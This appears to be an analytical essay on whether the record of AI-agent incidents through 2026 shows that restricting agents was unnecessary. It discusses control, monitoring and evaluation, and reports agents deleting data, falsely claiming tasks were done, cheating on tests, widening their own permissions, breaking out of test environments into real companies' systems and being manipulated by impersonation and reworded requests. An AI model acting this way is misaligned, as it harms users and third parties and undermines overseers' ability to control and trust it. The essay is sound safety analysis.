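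Other errors inflate the numbers. A screenshot is easy to fake, and a joke or an exaggerated story can attract more attention than an accurate one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to shared chats much more reliable, because users cannot doctor them, but these links usually come from chatbots and leave out much of what agents do on a computer. Some cases rely on a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour. A famous incident can increase the count even after researchers merge duplicate reports, because it prompts people to look for similar behaviour and post what they find.

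People also make mistakes when they retell or classify the cases. Eastern Eye says the gym agent got its user a place in the class, but he had only moved from fourth to third on the waiting list. The OECD entry on the July figures, which was labelled by an AI system, lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. That label is probably wrong, because most of the incidents did no significant harm.

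These errors affect small incidents much more than large ones. A lost folder may never be noticed, and a false report of one may go unchallenged, but thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in losses would be very hard to hide, even if investigators took a long time to trace them to an agent. The finding that no catastrophe occurred is therefore much more reliable than any of the monthly totals, though it only loosely limits how high the risk of one could be.

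AI companies could supply much of the missing data. They know roughly how many tasks their agents run, and they could search a random sample of conversations for incidents instead of waiting for users to complain. Researchers want governments to require companies to monitor and report serious cases, according to Eastern Eye. Such a rule would give the first real incident rates for company-run agents and for open scaffolds that call a company's model. It would not cover agents running on downloaded models, because no provider sees their traffic.

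## Were restrictions on agents unnecessary?

Optimists conclude from more than three years of mostly small incidents that agents did not need boxing. The best arguments for this view come from people who accept that the incidents happened but think ordinary caution can deal with them. Few of them want to remove all limits on agents, so much of the dispute is about which limits are worth imposing.

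### The comparison with cars

The political writer Richard Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, points out that dangerous technologies usually show their dangers quickly. Cars, aeroplanes, railways, guns and nuclear weapons all killed people as soon as they came into use. Agents look safe by that standard. Many people have run them unsupervised since 2023, and most of the known harm is lost files, stolen data and embarrassment. This is strong evidence against the boldest early forecasts, such as the warning that AIs with free access to the web would soon wreak havoc.

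The comparison is a weaker guide to the future, because the models inside agents change much faster than cars do. Some technologies also did their damage slowly. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone inhales it, and chemists linked the gases in refrigerators and spray cans to the ozone layer more than forty years after companies began using them. Agents could be doing slow, scattered harm too, for example through password thefts that nobody has noticed.

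Hanania also compares most of the more alarming AI security incidents to a test in which engineers remove a car's seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes, crash it, and conclude from the state of the dummies that cars are inherently unsafe. He was writing after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the digital forensics company ElcomSoft, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agent's refusals to help with hacking for an internal benchmark, and the agent went looking for the answers to the test.

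Hanania is right that such a test can't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. But a crash test takes place on a closed track, whereas OpenAI's agent got into another company's live systems. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train the refusals out of it, so OpenAI's test is a fair guide to what such a person could do with a downloaded model of the same ability.

### Can ordinary institutions absorb the harm?

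The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given the fullest account of why society should be able to cope with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that market forces would keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be profitable. They also expected organisations to try each system on unimportant work before using it for anything important. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. They expected its owners to shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

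They had little faith in trained refusals as a defence against criminals. A model that writes a persuasive email usually can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, since the harmful plan exists only in the criminal's software. To judge, the model would need access to more private data, which creates new risks. So they wanted most of the defences to be downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff who recognise a trick.

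Self-driving cars were their main evidence that the market rewards caution. Waymo had the strongest safety culture of the four companies they compared and was also the most successful, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was closing down. They acknowledged that social media had gone differently. When a car crashes, everybody knows which company is responsible, but researchers still argue about what harm recommendation algorithms do, so the companies behind them face milder consequences.

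Agents fall somewhere between the two. Crane knew within minutes which agent had deleted his database and complained publicly about the companies involved. But the person Bird's agent removed from a gym waiting list might never have learned why.

OpenClaw handled Summer Yue's toy inbox well for weeks, but that didn't predict how it would treat her real one. Her experience counts against the idea that agents earn trust gradually. A trial on easy tasks is useful only if they resemble the hard ones in the ways that matter, and an owner often can't tell in advance which ways those are.

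Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised part of their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They think known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and they want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. But they think one important prediction has held up, that misbehaving agents would attract attention while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm.

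The admission matters because their original optimism depended on those precautions. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they were describing society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also think extra money would do more good if spent on control (limits and monitoring that work even when an agent misbehaves) than on alignment. Control closely resembles boxing, so the most careful optimists are arguing for restrictions, though much looser ones than Yudkowsky's opponents proposed in 2002.

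### Are current models well behaved by default?

Other optimists put more trust in the models themselves, and some researchers now think alignment is mostly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* disputes that conclusion but explains why optimism grew. In the 2010s the leading systems learned by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. It wasn't clear how anyone would teach such a system human values. Language models learn from human writing, so they start with a lot of information about what people approve of.

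One forum writer argued that models misbehave in tests largely because the testers have hinted that they should. In one experiment, a trading agent made an illegal trade after colleagues pressed it to make money and gave it secret news of a merger. Instructions that strongly discouraged such behaviour cut the rate almost to zero. One of his critics replied that, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when told to report that a task was impossible. Lemkin's and Yue's agents had also disobeyed clear instructions.

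*Have we already lost?* (2026), a more pessimistic essay from the same online community, lists models' good behaviour among its reasons for hope. Although models had grown much larger, its author had not seen them coherently pursue particular goals or commit deliberate sabotage inside AI companies. The essay appeared before the break-in at Hugging Face, but an agent that hunts for test answers isn't obviously pursuing a lasting goal of its own.

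The alignment researcher Boaz Barak gives a more cautious version in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026). The graphs represent his intuitions, not measurements. He thinks more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, but that the improvement is too slow to keep up with the rising stakes. For example, if a new model makes half as many serious mistakes, but its owner trusts it with work in which a mistake does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is five times as great.

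Researchers also studied agents in realistic set-ups from 2 to 22 February 2026. *Agents of Chaos* reports 16 case studies and classes eight as harmful and four as defensive. The harm went as far as the partial takeover of a system, and in several cases agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. Because the researchers chose which cases to write up, eight out of 16 is not a failure rate. Still, the study makes it hard to accept without qualification that agents are "well behaved by default".

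Better behaviour should make accidents rarer. It does less to limit the damage each one does, because an agent can still delete a database by mistake if its access token allows it to.

### What would boxing have cost?

The people who ran free agents benefited from taking the risk. The news site Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security company Snyk on developers who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep, and engineers whose agents fixed failing tests while they were away from their desks. United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* describes an OpenClaw agent that negotiated $4,200 off a car by email while its owner slept. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists more routine uses that probably matter more, such as compiling research, drafting reports and responding to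 customers' enquiries.

These stories are selected, as the accidents are, and they don't show how much time the average user saved. Some of them involve the same kind of initiative as the accidents, which people enjoy when the agent guesses correctly what they want. United Nations University mentions an agent that filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance denial without being asked, and another that created a dating profile for its owner and began screening matches.

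In March 2026, OpenClaw's developers tightened the default for new local installations. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), these installations started with a "messaging" profile that lacked the earlier default's broad tools for coding and running the computer. The agent could still hold conversations, but its owner had to choose a wider profile before it could edit files or run commands.

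CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article on an unofficial site for users, reports that complaints began at once. People called the agent "dumb now" and said it was "just chatting". One asked it to read a file in its own workspace and found that it had no tool for reading. Experienced users could fix this by changing one setting, but CoClaw thought newcomers might decide the product was only a chatbot and leave. The article draws on three days of public posts and doesn't give figures for how many people left.

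Within about two weeks, the developers changed the default again. According to OpenClaw's *Onboarding (macOS App)*, new installations got a "coding" profile, which restored file and command tools without granting full access. The timing suggests that the complaints influenced the change, though the only reason given in the documentation is that new users should keep these tools.

Even the unpopular messaging profile was far less restrictive than a sealed box, because the agent could still exchange messages with the outside world. A sealed box would have removed most of what people wanted from OpenClaw. For example, it would have prevented the car negotiation, which an agent could have handled with its own email address and no power to pay for anything.

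### How free were the free agents?

The period since 2023 has been only partly a trial of AI without restrictions, because a free scaffold usually calls a model that its owner doesn't control. In a privacy warning, IMDA notes that OpenClaw agents typically depend on an outside model such as Claude or GPT, so the owner's messages and files may pass through the provider's computers. To escape the provider's refusals, monitoring and bans, a person has to run a downloaded model and train it further to remove its refusals.

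| Restraint | Agent that calls a company's model | Agent on a downloaded model without refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | Present, but people can get round them | Gone |
| Monitoring by the provider | Present | Gone |
| Account bans | Present | Gone |
| The owner stopping the agent | Works if somebody is watching | The same |
| Backups and delayed deletion | Depend on whoever stores the data | The same |
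| Passwords and checks on other people's systems | Depend on those systems | The same |
| The law | Applies to the owner | Applies, but police have no provider's records to use |

The loss of refusals may be the smallest of these losses. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 got round Claude's refusals by exploiting the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor had described. Only monitoring and account bans stopped them, and a spy running a downloaded model would have faced neither.

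Removing refusals doesn't make a model act against its owner. If anything, it makes the model more obedient, so the added danger comes mostly from owners who want to do harm. An agent that misreads a Windows junction will delete the same files with or without refusals.

There is little evidence of harm from fully free agents. In most of the famous incidents where the model is publicly known, it was a company's. ChaosGPT called GPT-3.5, the gym and PocketOS agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and MJ Rathbun's owner used models from several companies. Harm from private models could go unreported, because nobody keeps central logs of them and a criminal who uses one has no reason to publicize it. The record since 2023 mainly covers agents under partial restraint, so it doesn't show that agents with none of the first three restraints in the table would have been harmless.

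### Bans, guidance and changed defaults

Some employers restricted OpenClaw almost as soon as they heard of it. In January 2026, when it was still called Clawdbot, Jason Grad told the 20 employees of his technology start-up to keep it off company hardware and away from work accounts. Wired published his message the next month, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. A Meta executive told Wired that members of his team would risk their jobs if they ran it on their regular work laptops. *History Repeats* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the South Korean companies Kakao, Naver and Karrot banned it from their corporate networks.

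OECD's AI-generated summary, *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, lists Meta among the companies that banned OpenClaw. But the order Wired describes came from one executive and covered only his own team's laptops.

On 19 February, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advised people not to run the program on any standard personal or work computer. Organisations that wanted to try it should use a separate machine or a dedicated virtual one, create accounts for the agent with few privileges, and give it no sensitive data. They should also check the agent's memory for planted instructions and be ready to wipe and rebuild the machine. Microsoft assumed that an agent which browses the web and installs add-ons will eventually process something malicious, so it prioritised containing the damage and recovering from it. Microsoft sells many of the security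 tools the guidance recommends, but most of the basic advice requires none of them.

Singapore's IMDA followed with guidance on 14 May. According to the agency, a public tracker had listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April, more than ten of them critical. IMDA recommended using several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with access to everything. It also recommended that software enforce human approval for serious or irreversible actions, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask, as Yue's apparently did. It advised keeping the off switch, network limits and activity logs where the agent cannot change them. This is sensible, given that Codex, according to one user's post, had widened its own permissions to write a file.

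Companies that run agents and hosting services changed some defaults after accidents. Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones, and Railway began applying its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. OpenClaw's changes have been less consistent. At the end of March, OpenClaw announced in its release notes (2026) that it would block an add-on by default if the safety scan failed or found dangerous code, although the owner could override this. By August, owners could set each session to read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, but existing sessions kept their old settings, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026). In September, sandboxing was still off by default and commands still ran without an approval prompt, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*.

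Asking users for approval more often would not necessarily have helped. OpenClaw's developers admit in their security roadmap that requests for approval arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that after a few minutes users switch to "YOLO mode", which stops the requests. The developers want to ask less often and show more clearly what a command would do, including any deletion hidden inside a longer command, but they decline to promise that agents will be free of risk.

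### Did people adapt in time, or were the limits needed all along?

An optimist could call this a success. Grad acted within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular, before most of its known accidents. Microsoft published detailed advice within four months of the program's release. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, and the companies that hosted it changed their systems. According to *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, the break-in at Hugging Face led to questions from Congress, an industry pledge and disclosures from two other AI companies. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that ranks loss of control of AI as the world's most pressing problem.

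The same events also suggest that the limits on agents should have been there from the start. That is the simplest explanation if people keep adding the same limits after each accident. Security specialists have long advised giving a program only the access its job requires, so it was already clear before anyone lost a database that a token for managing web domains shouldn't be able to delete one.

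Both accounts are right about part of the record, because a limit can be necessary and still arrive in time. The main question is whether the harm in the meantime was tolerable, and for the accidents so far it mostly was, at least for people with a backup. But 80,000 Hours argues that we can't count on the damage staying small, and learning from accidents works only if the first serious one is small enough to recover from.

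Adaptation has also been uneven. It worked fastest where the victim was a paying customer, as Lemkin was at Replit, or where a company had security staff to read Microsoft's advice. Hobbyists had less help, and OpenClaw's brief experiment with a safer default suggests that competition for users can push developers towards less safe defaults. That counts against the prediction that markets will favour well controlled AI. Users notice immediately when an agent refuses to read a file, but they may never learn that the refusal prevented an accident.

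### Total isolation and limited permissions

People often use "boxing" for two different policies. Total isolation cuts an agent off from the internet, live data and other people's systems. Limited permissions let it act, but only with the files, accounts and commands its job requires, and with a person's approval for anything drastic. Isolation would have prevented nearly every accident described since 2023, but it would also have kept the agents from doing their work. In most of the well-documented cases, limited permissions would probably have been enough to prevent the accident.

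The PocketOS deletion is a good example. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told Fortune (2026) that mistakes in setting permissions could give OpenClaw more authority than people realise. Crane made that kind of mistake with Cursor's agent and a Railway token. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion, and Cursor's agent could have kept working. The remedies OpenClaw users suggested on Reddit were also mostly limits of this sort.

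Microsoft's term "isolation" can mislead here, because it mainly means keeping the agent away from its owner's data. An agent on a separate machine may still have email, a web browser and a blog. MJ Rathbun's set-up was much like the one Microsoft advises, but it didn't protect Scott Shambaugh. Limiting the agent to approved sites wouldn't have protected him either, because its owner wanted it to use GitHub and write a blog. Human review would have been more useful, and IMDA recommends it before an agent sends communications on an organisation's behalf.

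A hypothetical example shows why limited permissions usually beat both a sealed box and no limits at all, and why owners may not adopt them. Suppose an agent saves its owner $10 worth of time a day and has a one in 1,000 chance each day of causing a $2,000 accident. The expected loss is $2 a day, so the agent is worth $8 a day without limits and nothing in a sealed box. A permission limit that costs $1 a day in inconvenience and prevents 90% of the expected loss raises the agent's value to $8.80. But if half of the loss falls on strangers, the limit saves the owner only 90 cents a day, which is less than the $1 it costs, so an owner who cares only about their own money will leave it off.

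The kind of liability that Kapoor and Narayanan propose for AI companies would correct this if it also applied to owners, because the owner would then bear the whole $2. A small chance of catastrophe would change the calculation much more. A one in ten million chance each day of the agent causing $1 billion of damage would add $100 a day to the expected loss, ten times the value of the time the agent saves its owner. Total isolation would then be the better choice unless the permission limit removed almost all of that risk. Three years of small accidents provide a good estimate of the $2, but almost no information about a risk as rare as one in ten million.

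## Were the agents too weak to do serious harm?

Pessimists say the accidents since 2023 have been small because the agents couldn't yet have caused large ones. In their view, agents become dangerous once their ability passes a certain level, so quiet years below that level don't show that more capable agents will be safe. The agents were weak at first. In 2023 the best model could handle programming tasks that take a person a few minutes, and by late 2026 the best could handle about a week's work. But weakness is now a less complete explanation, because some newer agents have proved able to break into real companies.

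### Why quiet years might mean little

Some harms grow in proportion to an agent's ability. An agent twice as good at writing fraudulent emails might steal about twice as much money. If all harms grew this way, the record would be reassuring. Accidents costing ten million or a hundred million dollars should then come well before one costing a billion, and few of these smaller accidents are known.

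Other harms, such as those that need a long plan of the kind that defeated Auto-GPT, are closer to all or nothing. An agent that copied itself would have an even sharper threshold, as epidemics do. Suppose it spreads to other people's computers, and the owners gradually find and delete the copies. If each copy makes 0.9 new ones on average before someone deletes it, one agent leads to about ten copies in total and the outbreak dies out. If each copy makes 1.1, the number can keep growing, and the fiftieth round of copying would produce over 100 on average. A small improvement in the agent would turn a nuisance into a lasting loss of control, even though every earlier outbreak had been small.

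This argument can be tested only if it specifies a level of ability, or at least a date, at which agents could do serious harm. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, comes closer than most to giving one. He thinks agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years, but he doesn't identify the particular ability that would make an agent catastrophic. He sees the recent break-ins by AI companies' agents as increasingly concerning, and expects "much worse to come" if progress continues at this pace and the industry doesn't give safety a higher priority. He also thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

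### Unable, or not inclined?

An agent that does no harm may be unable to, or it may be able but not inclined to. Inclination here means anything that would lead an agent to do harm, including a goal of its own, excessive zeal for its task or a willingness to obey a criminal.

If the agents were harmless because they were incapable, the next model may not be harmless. If they were capable but not inclined to do harm, a better model need not be more dangerous, provided that its training still works and nobody gives it a bad purpose. But people do give agents bad purposes. ChaosGPT had one but lacked the ability to carry it out, while the spies of 2025 had an agent good enough to help them. When someone with such a purpose runs a downloaded model that doesn't refuse requests, the model's only built-in safeguard is its lack of ability.

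Evaluators now assess what agents could do separately from whether they would attempt harmful actions. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how risky they are, does this in a June progress report (METR, 2026). It grades real incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also argues in layers. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment (aims the developers did not intend) is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour unnoticed. It also claims that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. A mistake in one layer would not matter much if the others were solid.

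Both ability and inclination are hard to measure when a model can tell it is being tested. The model might behave better than usual, or deliberately do worse at a task where success would alarm its developers. Anthropic admits that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Its report also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", which is close to the pessimists' threshold argument.

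### How much more the agents can do

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, and the 50% horizon is the length of task at which the curve gives it an even chance. One way to write such a curve is

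p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the agent's horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task. It isn't the time for which an agent can run unsupervised, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

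*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. GPT-4, the best model of spring 2023, had a horizon of about five minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown almost 500-fold since GPT-4, doubling about nine times in three and a half years.

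That number should be read with caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person half an hour are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So the early gains over GPT-4's five minutes reflected little real improvement, and most of the improvement came later. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR warned in the spring that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks.

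A 50% chance of success is also a low standard. If *b* is 1, chosen only for illustration, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on 10-hour tasks and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them. Agents are therefore still unreliable for long plans that have to work the first time.

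The pessimists care more about the speed of the trend than about any single figure. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best agents of a year ago had about a tenth of today's horizon, so for most of the quiet period agents were much weaker than the current ones. As a rough exercise, suppose a catastrophic plan needs a certain amount of skilled human work and the trend continues from a horizon of 40 hours.

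| Skilled work the plan needs | Months until the 50% horizon reaches it |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 hours (one person for about six months) | 17 |
| 10,000 hours (one person for about five years) | 29 |
| 100,000 hours (ten people for about five years) | 41 |

If two people's estimates of how much work the plan needs differ tenfold, their estimates of when agents could do it differ by only a year. This is not a forecast, because the trend may slow down and nobody knows whether hours of work are the right measure of danger. But it shows why a pessimist can be very unsure about the threshold and still worry about the next few years.

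Good evidence also suggests that the agents remain worse than the headline figure implies. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, since METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the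 standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Poor judgement would probably spoil an agent's attempt to cause a catastrophe if the plan depended on reading people and changing course over many months. It is less of an obstacle to breaking into computers, where an agent usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked. Agents have improved fastest at work that gives quick, clear feedback, so they could become dangerous hackers well before they are any good at running a company.

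The threshold argument is also much weaker for harm that an attacker can divide into many short jobs. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so someone sending fraudulent messages to millions of people wouldn't need an agent with a 1,000-hour horizon. Agents have been good enough for short jobs like that since 2025 at the latest, and no catastrophe has followed. For this kind of harm, email filters, banks' checks and the limited number of willing criminals explain the lack of catastrophe better than the agents' weakness does.

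### Low risk, but for what reason?

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

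The review was fairly lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the criticism in the published text suggests that the veto power did little to soften it.

The pessimists' best support is probably the conclusion of professional evaluators that a leading company's case for safety relied mainly on its models being too weak to do serious harm. An assurance based on weakness won't hold for long. If the trend in METR's time horizon has continued, the best agents of early December can handle tasks about two and a half times as long as the best agents of mid-July could. However, the evaluators' conclusion is narrower than the pessimists' claim, because it concerns harm from the models' own misalignment and doesn't cover what spies and criminals might do with them.

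A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was "very low but not negligible". By 2026 the wording had changed to "low". This suggests a higher risk, but it proves little because the two reports define the risk differently.

METR's second review, in November, examined the risk that AI might speed up AI research. If models can do much of the work of improving their successors, AI abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. Companies set early warning thresholds for this risk below the level they consider dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

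The review shows that even a defined threshold is hard to use. METR had a great deal of private data from Anthropic, but almost four months after the date in question it could still say only that a crossing was plausible. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous risk report, which makes comparison over time harder. The public has much less information for noticing when agents reach the dangerous level.

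### Six OpenClaw agents and twenty researchers

These reviews concern models inside a company. *Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, is the best study of how free agents behave when people put pressure on them. The study used six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a command line. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

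It was often easy to get the agents to do harm. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed a "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and wiped its own email set-up. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the email program by hand. Ash also gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who wasn't its owner, after he complained about a technical fault and said he was short of time. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number from an email, but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when somebody asked for it.

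One researcher copied the display name of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation because the account's user number didn't match the owner's. But when the researcher opened a new private conversation, Ash accepted the name and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions. In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a shared "constitution" that the researcher could edit at any time. Ash then tried to talk other agents into shutting down and removed several people from the chat server. It refused such instructions about half the time, but the researcher reworded each one until it complied.

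The agents also resisted some attacks. Ash would not forge the sender of an email, even after several assurances that it was a harmless exercise. One agent turned down more than 14 versions of an attempt to make it spread malicious instructions or ignore its limits. Jarvis could have altered stored emails directly but refused to. Two agents rejected a message from someone posing as the owner, who said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Their check was poor, though, because they asked for confirmation through the Discord account that the message said was compromised.

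The agents did little on their own, which is the most relevant result for the pessimists. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, so each could have kept working on its own projects. The researchers were surprised that the agents hardly ever did this and kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. The agents did harm mostly because they obeyed too many people. This is some comfort about AI with its own goals, at least for the models of early 2026, but an agent that obeys strangers becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow. The gym and matplotlib cases suggest that other free agents that year showed more initiative.

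Steinberger, one of OpenClaw's developers, and a colleague called the study fundamentally flawed, according to *The Premise*, a page on an unofficial site about OpenClaw. One reason they gave was that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one user, and the researchers had put it in a chat room full of people. The researchers concede that their set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. They had also given the agents wider permissions than the default.

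The objection is strong but limited. Seven of the eight cases the study labels harmful began with someone other than the owner, and in the eighth a model provider cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects. A careful owner would have avoided most of this. But many owners were not careful and left tens of thousands of control panels on the open internet, and any assistant that reads email receives messages from strangers. The objection also doesn't affect the finding that the agents mostly waited for orders, even when given more freedom than OpenClaw recommends.

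### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were not freely available, and OpenAI had lowered their safeguards for the test. The models included an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

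Even so, the event is some evidence against the claim that agents are too weak to do serious harm. OpenAI concluded that abilities which had looked theoretical "do apply in real-world settings". The company involved was real and had its own security staff, so the agents had done more than solve an artificial puzzle.

The event was still far from a catastrophe, so it is consistent with METR's opinion three months later that limited ability kept the risk low. An agent can be good enough to break into a company without being able to stay hidden there or use the access to cause billions in damage. Hugging Face's security team detected the agents and stopped them, and OpenAI's team had also noticed unusual activity. At that point, the main protection was human monitoring rather than the agents' weakness, which counts in favour of the view that other restraints have kept harm low.

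The agents' inclinations are harder to describe. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the hack "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". OpenAI describes its models as fixated on passing the test, though "rogue" suggests an agent with purposes of its own. OpenAI's description does little to weaken the case for boxing, because an agent can ignore a boundary without being hostile, and a company that loses control of its servers has the same problem whatever the agent was after.

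Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of engineered systems, regarded the break-in as an engineering failure. On that reading, OpenAI put capable agents in a test environment that could not hold them, and should build a better one. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that known methods would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's response gives this view some support, because it introduced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity" that had apparently been available before the break-in.

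Max Tegmark, who had complained in 2023 that industry was connecting powerful AI to the internet, saw the event as a warning. His view and Khlaaf's are more compatible than they look. The same test environment would probably have held Auto-GPT, and it failed because the agents had become much better. The real disagreement is about whether engineers will improve their boxes as fast as the agents improve over the next few years. One failure can't settle that, but it does show that a leading AI company misjudged how strong a box it needed for a test designed to bring out dangerous abilities.

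Hanania's comparison of the break-in to a crash test is a good objection to treating it as typical behaviour, but not to using it to measure what agents can do. A crash test without seatbelts still measures how hard the car hits the wall, and removing agents' safeguards makes it clearer whether they are too weak to do serious harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each, Claude was told during a test that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet. The models were running without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. The cases show that Claude was able to break into real systems, but its inclination to do harm is even harder to judge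 than in OpenAI's case, since an agent that attacks what it takes for a practice target may just be following instructions.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is encouraging, but most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no chance to reach a real system, so four in 481 million is not a useful rate. More worryingly, the earliest case dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it in its own records only in August, after its first search had missed it. People who expect to notice clumsy early misbehaviour in time to respond are relying on somebody looking in the right place.

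The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that later ran the gym agent and two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. By February, people with free scaffolds could call a model closely related to one that had got into a real organisation's systems. Their agents had Anthropic's safeguards and mostly did errands. Weakness is therefore a doubtful explanation for how little harm free agents did in 2026, at least for computer break-ins.

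Downloadable models usually trail the best company models by some months. If the gap is six months, people will be able to run a model about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol on their own machines in early 2027, with its refusals trained out and no provider monitoring what it does.

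## How far should the absence of catastrophe change anyone's estimate?

Anyone who expected freely available agents to cause a disaster in 2023 or 2024 should have changed their mind a good deal by now. Most pessimists did not expect one, because they thought the agents of those years were too weak, so the absence of disaster in that period is weak evidence about whether they are right. The absence of disaster in 2025 and 2026 is better evidence, because agents had become much more capable. How much better depends on what each side expected beforehand, and few people wrote their expectations down.

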